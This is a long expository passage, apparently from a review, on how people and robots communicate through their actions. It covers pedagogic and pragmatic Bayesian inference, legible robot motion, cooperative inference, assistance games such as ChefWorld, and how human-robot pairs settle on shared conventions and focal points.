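*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) extends the model into a general account of communicating through action. It distinguishes instrumental planning, which aims to change the world, from belief-directed planning, which aims to change what an observer thinks. A fisherman who wants to catch a fish plans instrumentally. If he also wants to show someone how to fish, he has to plan for both effects at once.

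The account consists of four equations, each of which uses the one before it:

1. An instrumental demonstrator makes plans from her model of the world and her goals. The probability of seeing a particular sequence of actions and results is the probability of each plan times the probability that the plan produces that sequence, added up over all plans.
2. A literal observer multiplies that probability by his prior belief about the world and her goals, which gives his new belief.
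3. A belief-directed demonstrator plans in the same way as an instrumental one, but her model now includes the literal observer as well as the world. She can predict how each action will change his belief, and some of her goals concern that belief.
4. A pragmatic observer applies Bayes' rule again, with the belief-directed demonstrator in place of the instrumental one.

The sequence could continue with demonstrators who plan for pragmatic observers, and so on, but models of this kind usually predict people's behaviour well after only a few levels. The third equation also covers deception, since a demonstrator may be trying to hide her goal from the observer.

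Planning over beliefs explains behaviour that the 2016 model could describe only by listing whole paths. Under an ordinary policy, a person who returns to a square faces the same choice as before. If her policy also depends on the observer's belief, which has changed since, she can act differently on the second visit. For example, she might step onto orange, return, and then step onto purple. The reward for each step comes from the 2018 R_show formula, so the model can also balance teaching against lost points.

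Ho and colleagues had already fitted this model to the coloured-tile demonstrations. Adding the observer's belief significantly improved the fit for seven of the eight reward functions in the showing group and one in the doing group. In the later work, they estimated κ for each participant, and it averaged 5.3 for people who were showing and 2.6 for people who were doing. Although the doing group's average was above zero, the belief terms did not significantly improve the fit for that group.

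They then showed all 464 demonstrations to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Four people saw each demonstration, and the researchers told two of them that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. Demonstrations by the showing group raised the odds of a correct judgement by about half, while telling observers about the demonstrator's purpose raised the odds by only about 14 per cent.

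### When teaching carries a risk

In the next experiment, teaching could mean giving up points. Eighty people crossed a grid to a goal worth 50 points, losing one point for every step and ten for every red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player two squares instead of one. Strong jumpers did this three times out of four, and weak ones one time out of four. The jumpers were strong in some rounds and weak in others, and all participants knew which kind they had. Participants in the showing group also had a partner who would watch and say whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and these participants won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

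Any jump gives the partner some evidence, because a two-square move is three times as likely from a strong jumper as from a weak one. A jump aimed over a red tile can give him more. The demonstrator loses an average of 2.5 points to falls on such a jump if the jumper is strong and 7.5 if it is weak, so trying it suggests that the demonstrator expects the jumper to work, even if the jump fails. A right answer earns the demonstrator 100 points more than a wrong one, so with strong jumpers the risk is worth taking if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 2.5 percentage points compared with a safe jump.

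This works only if the observer thinks about what the demonstrator is trying to do. Ho and colleagues also simulated a demonstrator whose imagined observer only counts how often the jumpers work. This demonstrator jumps more than someone doing the task, but has no reason to take extra risks.

The showing group made 0.71 more jumps per round than the doing group, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. People risked losing points to teach, and the way they taught implies that they expected observers to reason about their intentions. These results are stronger evidence for belief-directed planning than the detours over coloured tiles, which carried no penalty.

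When 320 new participants watched the recordings, demonstrations by the showing group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. This time, telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to teach made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that this knowledge could add little because observers chose between only two possibilities instead of eight.

### What children copy

Developmental psychologists had found larger effects of an observer's expectations in young children, and *Communication in Action* offers an explanation for several of them. In a 2013 experiment by Király, Csibra and Gergely, infants watched an adult bend down and turn on a light by touching it with their head. The adult's hands were either free or holding a blanket. Beforehand, the adult either called the infant by name and made eye contact or did not interact with the infant at all.

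Infants whom the adult had addressed copied the head touch more often if the adult's hands had been free. Among infants the adult had not addressed, free hands made no detectable difference.

Ho and colleagues explain this by the difference between a literal and a pragmatic observer. A literal observer who sees an adult with free hands use their head to work the light considers two explanations, that the head is the best way to do it or that the adult made an odd choice. The first seemed unlikely beforehand, so it remains fairly unlikely. A pragmatic observer also considers that the adult chose the action to inform. An adult who wanted to teach the usual method would have used a hand, so using the head probably matters.

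If the adult's hands are busy, the adult can only use their head. Doing so shows that the light is worth switching on, but not whether heads are better than hands. A pragmatic observer draws that conclusion about the light more strongly and, with both hands free, uses a hand. The model therefore predicts that addressing the infant makes copying the head action more common when the adult's hands are free and less common when they are busy.

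The account applies similarly to a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman. Four-year-olds watched a block called a "blicket" pick up paperclips while an adult was tidying up. The adult either said "Look, watch this" and placed the block on the paperclips, placed it there silently, or dropped it on them and said "Oops!" The children then received blickets that were not magnetic. Those who had heard "Look, watch this" explored them longest and tried hardest to make the paperclips stick. The silent placement had no more effect than the accident. In the model, putting a block on paperclips doesn't help with tidying, so a literal observer treats the silent placement much like an accident.

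Ho and colleagues built these models after the results were known and had to choose values for the children's prior beliefs themselves, though the patterns held across a range of values. The modeling results make pragmatic interpretation a plausible explanation of what the children did, but they are weaker evidence than the results on risky jumps, for which the researchers collected new data.

### Robots that show what they are doing

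Roboticists had already applied the same idea with the robot as the demonstrator. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect it, meaning P(path | goal) is high. It is legible if an observer can work out the goal from the motion, meaning P(goal | path) is high.

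Suppose a robot arm reaches for the left of two cups that stand close together. The straight path is the most predictable, but for most of the way it could lead to either cup. Swinging out to the left takes longer but lets a person tell sooner which cup the arm is reaching for. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that making a motion predictable can conflict with making its goal clear early.

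In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) then wrote an algorithm that bends a robot's path to make it more legible, and tested the results on people new to robots. Exaggerating the motion helped up to a point, after which it became confusing and people grew less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. The algorithm therefore limits how far a path may depart from the expected one. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues found that legible motion also made physical collaboration between people and robots more fluent.

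The limit is necessary because Bayes' rule only compares the goals on the list. A bizarre path may be extremely unlikely for either cup but a thousand times more likely for the left one than for the right, and the formula then gives the left cup a probability of 99.9 per cent. A person watching the same path may start to wonder whether the robot is reaching for a cup at all. The 2016 model of showing guards against the same error by excluding paths that almost nobody would take while doing the task.

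## Reading actions as chosen to inform

If people sometimes act in order to teach, a robot that expects this can learn more from the same action. The robot still uses Bayes' rule, but with a different likelihood:

P_pragmatic(R | a) ∝ P_pedagogic(a | R) × P(R)

A pragmatic robot uses the probability that a person with goal R would take action a if she wanted to show her goal to a literal robot. The term "pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where pragmatics is the study of what listeners understand beyond the literal meaning of words. Milli and Dragan call this robot "pedagogic", after the kind of human it expects.

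### The walk along the pavement, read again

In the lawn example, the literal robot gives "grass allowed" a probability of 1/3 after the human takes the pavement and 1 after she crosses the grass. A pedagogic human considers these probabilities when choosing her route. If she is allowed on the grass, crossing it makes the robot certain of the truth, while taking the pavement lowers the probability of the truth to 1/3. If she isn't allowed, taking the pavement raises the probability of the truth to 2/3, while crossing the grass would make the robot certain that she is allowed.

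Suppose she always picks the most informative route. She then takes the pavement only when the grass is forbidden, so a pragmatic robot that sees her on the pavement is certain the grass is forbidden. The literal robot would never be certain, however many times she took the pavement. The robots see the same walk and differ only in what they assume she would have done if the grass had been allowed.

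Ho and colleagues found in experiments that real people are less consistent than this. Under a softer rule, she picks each route in proportion to the probability the literal robot would then give to her true goal. If the grass is allowed, those probabilities are 1/3 for the pavement and 1 for the grass. Dividing each by their total, 4/3, gives a 1/4 chance that she takes the pavement and 3/4 that she crosses the grass. If the grass is forbidden, she always takes the pavement. With an even prior, if she takes the pavement, the probability that the grass is allowed is therefore (1/4)/(1/4 + 1) = 1/5.

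A literal robot needs to see two trips along the pavement to reach 1/5. This difference can affect what the robot does next. If the short cut on the later errand gained the person 3.5 points instead of 3, and damaging forbidden grass still lost 5, the two robots would act differently after seeing one trip. The literal robot would take the short cut, expecting to gain about 0.17, while the pragmatic robot would expect to lose 0.5 and go round.

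In the formula from "Showing versus Doing", α = 1 gives proportional choice, and as α grows, the choice approaches always picking the most informative route. At α = 2, the answer after a trip along the pavement is already 1/11.

The reasoning can also go further. If the human knows that the robot is pragmatic, she can choose in proportion to the pragmatic robot's beliefs, and the robot can allow for that too. With proportional choice, each round gives:

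| Round | Chance that she takes the pavement if the grass is allowed | Probability that the grass is allowed, after a trip along the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (literal) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/9 |
| k | 1/(2k) | 1/(2k + 1) |

The probabilities approach zero, so the two players end up with the same code as when she always picks the most informative route. But they get there slowly, and the robot's probability doesn't fall below 1 per cent until the fiftieth round.

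### Cooperative inference

The end point of this process has a theory of its own, called cooperative inference. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017) defines it by two equations, one for a learner and one for a teacher:

P_L(h | d) ∝ P_T(d | h) × P_L0(h)

P_T(d | h) ∝ P_L(h | d) × P_T0(d)

Here h is a hypothesis, such as "grass forbidden", and d is a piece of data, such as a trip along the pavement. P_L0 is the learner's prior over hypotheses, and P_T0 describes any preference the teacher has for some data over others. Each equation depends on the result of the other, so both have to hold at once.

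Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, solve the equations with a table. Each cell is 1 if the action is compatible with the goal and 0 if it is not:

| | Grass allowed | Grass forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 1 | 1 |
| Grass | 1 | 0 |

Dividing each column by its total gives the human's choice probabilities. Dividing each row of the result by its total gives the robot's beliefs. Repeating the two steps produces the sequence 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on. Wang and colleagues use the same pattern of ones and zeros as their first example, but they start with the rows, so their learner's probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6.

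They proved that the two steps converge for any table with a finite number of actions and goals, as long as no row or column is all zeros. Earlier results covered only square tables. In a square table, the result depends on the possible complete pairings, which match each action with a different goal. The lawn example has only one complete pairing, which matches pavement with "forbidden" and grass with "allowed". The cell for taking the pavement when the grass is allowed is not in that pairing, so it shrinks to zero.

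The theory measures success by the cooperative index, the average probability that the learner identifies the right hypothesis from the teacher's data. In the lawn example, the index is 2/3 for a literal human and a literal robot. It rises to 4/5 in the second round and 6/7 in the third, and approaches 1 with further rounds. If every action were equally compatible with both goals, the index would stay at 1/2 no matter how many rounds the two players reasoned through.

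The certainty in the lawn example also depends on the zero in the table. If she strays onto forbidden grass 12 per cent of the time, as in the earlier variation, the columns start at 0.5 and 0.5 for "allowed" and 0.88 and 0.12 for "forbidden". Wang and colleagues showed that neither step changes the ratio between the products of the two diagonals, which here is (0.88 × 0.5)/(0.12 × 0.5), or about 7.3. When the steps converge, every row and column adds up to one, so the larger entry x satisfies x²/(1 − x)² ≈ 7.3, which gives x ≈ 0.73.

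After a trip along the pavement, the robot is therefore 73 per cent sure that the grass is forbidden, compared with 64 per cent for the literal robot. After a trip across the grass, it is 73 per cent sure that the grass is allowed, compared with 81 per cent for the literal robot. Mutual reasoning makes the pavement trip more informative and the grass trip less so, but no amount of it makes the robot certain.

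Both players also have to start from the same table. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves that small enough differences between their tables do little harm. How small they must be depends on the table and on how strongly the players favour the most informative choices. In one example with three messages and three hypotheses, the teacher's table leads to a perfect code. The largest entry in that table is 6, but changing a single zero to 0.1 in the learner's copy reduces the cooperative index from 1 to 0.41. As both players favour the most informative choices more and more strongly, the index falls to zero.

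*Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) extends the method to a teacher who gives examples one at a time. After each example, the teacher and learner update their shared table and normalise it again. In all these models, the only effect of the data is to inform the learner. But a person who chops tomatoes in front of a robot may care more about getting them chopped than about what the robot believes.

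### When the action also does the work

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, combined this kind of mutual reasoning with the assistance game. They drew on a model of teaching by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, in which a teacher prefers examples that lead the learner to believe the right hypothesis. In their model, as in any assistance game, the human teaches only as much as helps with the task.

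At each turn, the human sees the robot's action before choosing her own, because people can often tell what a robot is about to do from how it starts to move. The central quantity is Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward the pair can expect from state s if the robot's belief is b, the human's goal is θ, and they take actions aᴴ and aᴿ. Four equations define the solution.

1. The human makes a noisily rational choice: π_H(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)). Unlike a literal human's, her values take the robot's belief into account.
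2. The robot updates its belief with that choice rule as the likelihood: b′(θ) ∝ π_H(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) × b(θ).
3. The robot picks the action aᴿ that maximises Σ Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) × π_H(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) × b(θ), where the sum is over her possible actions and goals.
4. The value of a pair of actions is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows: Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ E[Q′(s′, b′, aᴴ′, aᴿ′; θ)]. The primes mark the next turn, when both players again follow the first three equations.

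These equations are circular. The value of her action depends on what the robot will believe after seeing it. That belief depends on how likely she was to take the action under each goal, and this likelihood depends on the action's value. In ordinary planning, the rule for moving from one state to the next is known in advance. Here, part of that rule, the belief update, depends on the values the planner is trying to calculate.

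Backward induction limits the circular dependence to one turn at a time. On the last turn there is no future, so Q is just the immediate reward and the human's choice probabilities follow directly. One turn earlier, the planner has already computed the later values for every belief the robot might hold, so it only has to find values, choice probabilities and a belief update for that turn that are consistent with one another. It repeats this for each earlier turn until it reaches the first.

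The lawn example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the person walks first and the robot then runs its errand, with β = 1 and no discounting. The robot's shortcut is worth 3 points if the grass is allowed and −2 if it is forbidden, and going around is worth 0. The person loses 5 points if she walks on forbidden grass.

The calculation starts with the last turn, which is the robot's. The robot should take the short cut only if the probability that the grass is allowed is above 2/5. A convenient first guess about the person's walk is that she is literal. The probability is then about 1/3 if she took the pavement and 99 per cent if she crossed the grass, so the robot goes round in the first case and takes the short cut in the second.

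Given those responses, crossing allowed grass is worth 3 points more to her than taking the pavement. By the first equation, she takes the pavement only 4.7 per cent of the time if the grass is allowed. The probability that the grass is allowed, given a trip along the pavement, therefore falls from about 1/3 to 4.5 per cent. The robot still goes round, so her values do not change and the calculation has settled.

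If the short cut gained only 1 point, she would have less reason to signal, and the probability would be 21 per cent. In this model, unlike in cooperative inference, the strength of the inference depends on how much she would gain from being understood.

The solution assumes that she can calculate the robot's belief or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and it treats her errors in doing so as part of the noise in her choices. Some games have more than one solution, so the two players must also settle on the same one.

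### ChefWorld

Fisac and colleagues tested the equations in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen stocked with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toast and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. The human and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast, so the human cannot finish either dish alone. They earn a reward only if they make the dish she wants.

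In one scenario, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes that she wants salad. On the second turn she does nothing. A literal robot in this model expects her to act as if it already knew the recipe. Someone who wanted salad might leave the next step to the robot, so her pause does not correct its mistake. A pragmatic robot expects her to realise that it is unsure. If she had wanted salad, she could have chopped spinach, which would have advanced the salad and ruled out soup. Because she waited instead, the robot infers that she wants soup.

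She acts the same way with both robots, but only the pragmatic one helps her finish the soup. So in this scenario the whole improvement comes from how the robot interprets her actions.

Fisac and colleagues also solved games with four recipes, in which the robot starts with an even belief. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right one:

| Human's choices | Standard IRL | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
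|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

At β = 1, the human makes so many mistakes that both pairs usually fail. At β = 2.5, the pragmatic pair does about as well as the standard pair does with a human who never makes mistakes.

All these humans were simulated and followed the choice rule in their robot's model of them. The table therefore shows the benefit of teaching and pragmatic interpretation when that model is correct. The comparison also changes both the human and the robot at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement comes from each.

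A later experiment by Malik and colleagues separates the two. In their cooking game with four recipes, a noisy but pedagogic simulated human succeeded 97 per cent of the time with a robot that expected her to be both, and 75 per cent of the time with a robot that expected a noisy literal human. With a robot that expected a literal human who made no mistakes, the success rate was again 97 per cent. A pedagogic human therefore did not always need a pragmatic robot, and the amount of noise the robot expected also affected success.

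### A faster way to solve the game

To solve ChefWorld, Fisac and colleagues had to approximate the robot's continuous range of beliefs with a finite set. Malik and colleagues' algorithm is exact if the human is rational. It uses the fact that she knows her own goal to avoid searching through most of her possible decision rules.

Their method uses conditional plans for the robot, where a plan σ gives the robot's current action and a further plan for each action the human might take. For example, the robot prepares meat, then prepares bread if the human prepared bread, tomatoes if she prepared tomatoes, and nothing if she also prepared meat. The method stores each plan's value V for every combination of world state and goal.

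With a plan fixed, the value of each of her actions is an ordinary average:

Q_H(s, θ, aᴴ; σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) × V(s′, θ; σ[aᴴ])

Here σ[aᴴ] is the plan the robot follows after seeing her take action aᴴ, and the sum is over the next states s′. The value of the whole plan is then

V(s, θ; σ) = R(s; θ) + γ max Q_H(s, θ, aᴴ; σ)

where the maximum is over her actions. The plan lists responses to her actions, so she can calculate what each action will lead to without first working out what the robot will believe. That breaks the circle in the 2017 equations. The belief enters only when the robot compares plans, averaging each plan's value over the goals it considers possible.

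The method now has to search only the robot's own actions. If the robot has four actions, there are four options to search at each step, however many recipes there are. Malik and colleagues proved that the method still finds the best policy for the robot.

To model a noisy human, they replace the maximum with an average weighted by her choice probabilities. The method requires only that those probabilities depend on her action values, so it covers noisily rational choice and many other models of human error.

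The exact method solved two-ingredient games with up to six recipes in about 0.3 seconds. It took five seconds on a three-ingredient problem that the standard method could not solve in two hours. Approximate versions handled seven ingredients, and the largest game had roughly 10¹⁰ states.

The solutions also contained signals that nobody had programmed. In the game with a sandwich and tomato soup, a literal human who wants a sandwich begins with meat or bread, and one who wants soup begins with any of the three ingredients. If she begins with bread, a robot with an even prior is only 60 per cent sure that she wants a sandwich. In the best solution, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Meanwhile, the robot prepares meat. A sandwich needs three units of food and the pair can prepare four in two turns, so she can pause once if the robot understands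 what the pause means.

In ChefWorld, waiting showed that the person wanted soup, because someone who wanted salad would have chopped spinach. Here it shows that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. Since the meaning of waiting differs between the two cases, a robot could not look it up in a fixed list.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot with twelve people, who each cooked with both a pragmatic and a literal virtual robot. The researchers told participants which robot was designed to treat their actions as teaching. Each human-robot pair had two turns to make one recipe from a set of two to five. The pragmatic robot did significantly better with five recipes, but there was no detectable difference with fewer. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the pragmatic robot. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots,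 and one had picked ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". These results are encouraging, but ten of the participants had a technical background, and the short tasks made teaching easy.

These games still had very few possible goals. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, all work before their Minecraft assistant considered fewer than 20. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac wrote in 2026 that planning over beliefs was still too slow for a robot to do while working with someone, and they proposed a shortcut for games in which one human action can be enough to identify the goal.

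### Teachers and learners trained in simulation

Researchers have also trained artificial agents to teach and interpret without solving a game. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) used two simulated robot arms, a teacher and a learner, that arranged three blocks into any of 35 configurations.

Suppose a green block and a red block are close together, a blue block is further away, and the teacher wants to show "blue next to green". If the teacher moves the blue block over to the other two, the learner cannot tell whether the goal was to put it next to green or next to red. Moving the green block to the blue one removes the ambiguity.

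The pedagogical teacher learned to do this through an extra reward. Whenever it reached a goal in training, it used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from its own movements, and it earned the reward if the inference was correct. In a test on pairs of easily confused goals, its demonstrations were ambiguous 9 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for an ordinary teacher. The pragmatic learner earned a similar reward for inferring its own goals from its movements.

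The main score multiplied the learner's accuracy at inferring goals by its success at reaching them. With 100 demonstrations per goal, an ordinary teacher and literal learner scored 0.15, while a pedagogical teacher and pragmatic learner scored 0.62. Replacing only the literal learner with the pragmatic one gave 0.52, and replacing only the ordinary teacher with the pedagogical one gave 0.31. The gap was much smaller with 1,000 demonstrations, when the ordinary teacher and literal learner scored 0.70 and the pedagogical teacher and pragmatic learner scored 0.82.

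Neither agent modeled the other. The learner inferred the goal of a demonstration from what its own goal would have been had it acted the same way, and the teacher told it whether each guess was right. The learner was therefore "pragmatic" in a looser sense than the robot in ChefWorld, because its likelihood did not account for the teacher choosing what to show.

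## How human and machine settle on a shared convention

Suppose a person wants a robot to pick up either a blue object or a red one, and she can communicate only by pressing a blue or a red button. If she presses the button that matches the object she wants, and the robot reads the buttons that way, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this convention is an equilibrium. The reverse convention is also an equilibrium. If she expects the robot to pick up the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue when she wants red, and a robot that expects this should pick up the red object.

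Fisac and colleagues use the button example to show that their fixed-point equations can have more than one solution. Two solutions are perfect codes, in which each button stands for a different object. In a third equilibrium, the human presses at random and the robot ignores the buttons. The robot is right half the time, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. With five buttons and five objects, there are 120 perfect codes.

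Mutual best response therefore does not fix what an action means. The standard philosophical account of how people settle such questions is David Lewis's, which in 1969 defined a convention as a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives greetings as an example. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek, and any of these works if everyone in the group does the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts agree that conventions are "up to us", meaning that neither human nature nor the rest of the world determines them. A person and a robot that have just met have no convention to rely on.

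### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a man who loses his wife in a department store. He cannot simply predict where she will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling calls such a place a focal point.

He tried several puzzles of this kind on what he admitted was an unscientific sample. When people were offered a prize for naming the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 chose heads and six chose tails. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they chose at random. When asked where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

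A focal point has to be conspicuous, and it helps if it is unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. Which points are conspicuous depends on the people. Schelling remarked that only someone who knows mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular area.

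For the buttons, most people would find the matching colours obvious. A robot will find the same code only if its designer builds in that preference or the robot learns it from people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have picked up this sense of what is obvious, using questions from two earlier experiments with people, in Amsterdam and Nottingham. On the Amsterdam questions, seven open-weight models that tried to coordinate agreed with one another about as well as people did. On the Nottingham questions, people did clearly better. They had relied on several kinds of prominence, while the models tended to choose whatever was central.

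Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above. More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first item in a randomly ordered list.

These scores compare agreement among models with agreement among people, so a high score does not show that a model and a person would choose the same thing. Aharon and colleagues also paired models with recorded human moves in a bargaining game, where two players separately decide who should get each disk on a board and both lose points if they disagree. The larger of the two models did about as well as a simple rule that gives each disk to the nearer player.

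### A limit on what a literal robot can learn

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a focal point that comes from the task itself, whereas Schelling's come from culture, habit and the look of a map. Both players can work out what the human would do if she were acting alone and use that as the starting point for reasoning about each other.

Their example is a building task with two possible four-block shapes, here called A and B. The human places the first block, which tells the robot nothing, because every shape needs a first block and she does not care where it stands. The robot puts the second block on top of it. Shape A then needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point:

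| Human's move, then robot's | Reward if she wants A | Reward if she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, up | 0 | 2 |
| Up, side | 0 | 2 |
| Up, up | −2 | 0 |

A literal human who wants A always places her block at the side, because that is her only good move. If she wants B, both moves are good and she makes each half the time. Let b be the probability that the robot gives to A beforehand. After a side move, Bayes' rule gives a literal robot the belief

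b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

This is the highest probability the machine can ever assign to A, because a move up rules A out. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. The calculation already assumes the human makes no mistakes, so a higher β cannot raise the ceiling.

After the human moves to the side, the robot should go to the side only if it thinks A is more likely than B. Its belief in A is then 2b/(1 + b), which is above 1/2 only when b is above 1/3. If b is 1/4, for example, its belief in A rises only to 0.4, so it puts its block on top and finishes shape B. If she moves up instead, the robot is certain that she wants B and goes to the side to finish it. So when b is below 1/3, the robot won't build A whichever move she makes.

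The ceiling depends on how many equally good moves each goal allows. If her move is one of k good moves for her real goal and one of m for the other goal, the robot's belief in her real goal changes from b to mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). If both goals have the same good moves, the literal robot learns nothing from her choice. The same kind of ceiling limits the literal robot in the lawn example, but the walker can take the pavement again tomorrow, while the builder has only one move before the shape is finished.

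With these rewards, the human and robot can also be in a bad equilibrium. When b is below 1/3, the literal robot's policy is to go up after a side move and to the side after a move up. Against that policy, a human who wants A gets 0 whichever move she makes, and one who wants B gets 2 either way. Neither the literal human nor the robot can gain by changing policy, so the two are in equilibrium even though they never build A. With b = 1/4, they earn 1.5 points on average when they could earn 2.

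### One round of reasoning from the literal human

To solve this problem, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot reason through four levels, three of which exist only in its model.

1. The literal human pursues her goal as if she were working alone.
2. The literal robot expects her to do so. After her move it updates its belief and makes a noisily rational choice, with its own parameter βᴿ.
3. The pedagogic human predicts how the literal robot will respond to each of her moves and picks the move with the best joint result.
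4. The pragmatic robot assumes that the real human reasons like the pedagogic one, and takes the best action given what it infers.

Let x be the probability that the literal robot goes to the side after she does, and y the probability that it goes up after she does. The pedagogic human gets the value of each move from the rewards above. If she wants A, for instance, a side move earns 2 when the robot follows her and 0 when it doesn't, which makes 2x on average. With b = 1/4 and βᴿ = 1, x is 0.40 and y is 0.12:

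| She wants | Value of side | Value of up |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2x = 0.80 | −2y = −0.24 |
| B | 2(1 − x) = 1.20 | 2(1 − y) = 1.76 |

If she wants A, moving to the side is always better, because 2x is positive and −2y is negative. If she wants B, moving up is better whenever x is greater than y, which is always the case. A move up convinces the literal robot that she wants B, which gives it a strong reason to go to the side, while a side move leaves it in some doubt. A literal human who wants B has no preference between the two moves, but a pedagogic one moves up to avoid leaving the robot in doubt.

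Side now means A, and up means B. If the human makes no mistakes, the pragmatic robot is certain of her goal after one move, provided its starting belief did not rule out either shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare this code to a focal point that is obvious because of how the literal human behaves.

The noise in the second level is essential. If the imagined literal robot never made a mistake and b were below 1/3, x and y would both be zero. Each of the human's moves would then be worth 0 if she wanted A and 2 if she wanted B, so the reasoning would stop at the bad equilibrium. With a little noise, a side move is slightly more likely to lead to A, and a perfectly rational human acts on even a slight difference.

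A human who makes mistakes needs a larger difference in value between her moves. With b = 1/4, βᴿ = 1 and β = 5 for the human, the pragmatic robot's belief in A after a side move is just over 85 per cent. If βᴿ is 10 instead, the difference shrinks to about 0.04 points and the belief reaches only 29 per cent. No actual robot behaves in this noisy way. The designer picks βᴿ, and the choice affects how much the pragmatic robot infers from a real person's move.

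Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in the limit of perfect rationality, one round of this reasoning is enough for the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot to form the best equilibrium whenever two conditions hold. First, the human's best actions for one goal must not overlap with her best actions for any other. Second, signalling the goal must not reduce the pair's reward, meaning that each of these actions, followed by the robot's best response, earns as much as the pair could earn if the robot had known the goal from the start. No pair can do better than one in which both players know the goal, and this pair does as well as that for every goal. Since the players share the reward, neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

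The algorithm first computes the literal human's choices, then the literal robot's beliefs and noisy responses, then the value of each human action for each goal. It assigns each goal the actions with the highest value. If two goals share an action, or if any assigned action loses reward, the algorithm reports that the method does not apply. Otherwise it returns the code. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times human actions times robot actions, which is eight in the block example. The algorithm is about as fast as planning for a robot that already knows the goal.

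The conditions exclude many tasks. Each goal needs its own action, so the human must have at least as many actions as goals. That isn't feasible in one step with the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses in the Minecraft experiment. The paperclip game doesn't meet the conditions either, because the human loses a little reward by making one of each. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the cases where an action narrows down the goals without identifying a single one.

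They describe the pragmatic robot as "corrigible", meaning only that the human can redirect it in one step, whatever it believed before. This sense of the word does not cover whether the robot would let her switch it off or rewrite its objective, which is what AI safety researchers usually mean by it.

The block example shows how reasoning can give two moves different meanings, but it is not a demanding test of whether the robot can use those meanings. The pragmatic robot puts its block at the side whatever the human does, because both shapes need another block there. A robot that ignored her would do just as well, and both robots would build A for a literal human who wanted B but happened to start at the side. The literal robot's error is to put its block on top after a side move, which takes the choice away from her.

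### Default meanings

The method cannot solve the button problem. Pressing a button does nothing for a person acting alone, so a literal human is indifferent between the buttons. The literal robot therefore learns nothing from a press, the pedagogic human has no reason to prefer one button, and the pragmatic robot learns nothing either. The reasoning needs to start with at least a slight bias toward one code.

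In language, the usual meanings of words provide a shared convention. *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) studies a speaker who wants to pick out one of several colours for a listener. If two shades are both roughly purple, the speaker may call the bluer one "blue" to tell them apart. Any code that gives each shade its own word would work equally well, such as "purple" for one and "green" for the other, but nobody speaks that way.

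Most models of how people settle this are iterated. They begin with literal meanings and let speaker and listener take turns responding to each other. Jacob and colleagues point out that the results can depend heavily on where the process starts and when it stops. They define instead what the players are trying to achieve. Each maximises

(probability of success) − λ × (distance from the default)

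leaving aside the cost of long or awkward messages. The default is a policy that describes how people generally use or interpret the words. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the player's policy matches the default and grows as the two differ. A large λ keeps the players close to ordinary usage. When λ is near zero, they can adopt almost any code that works.

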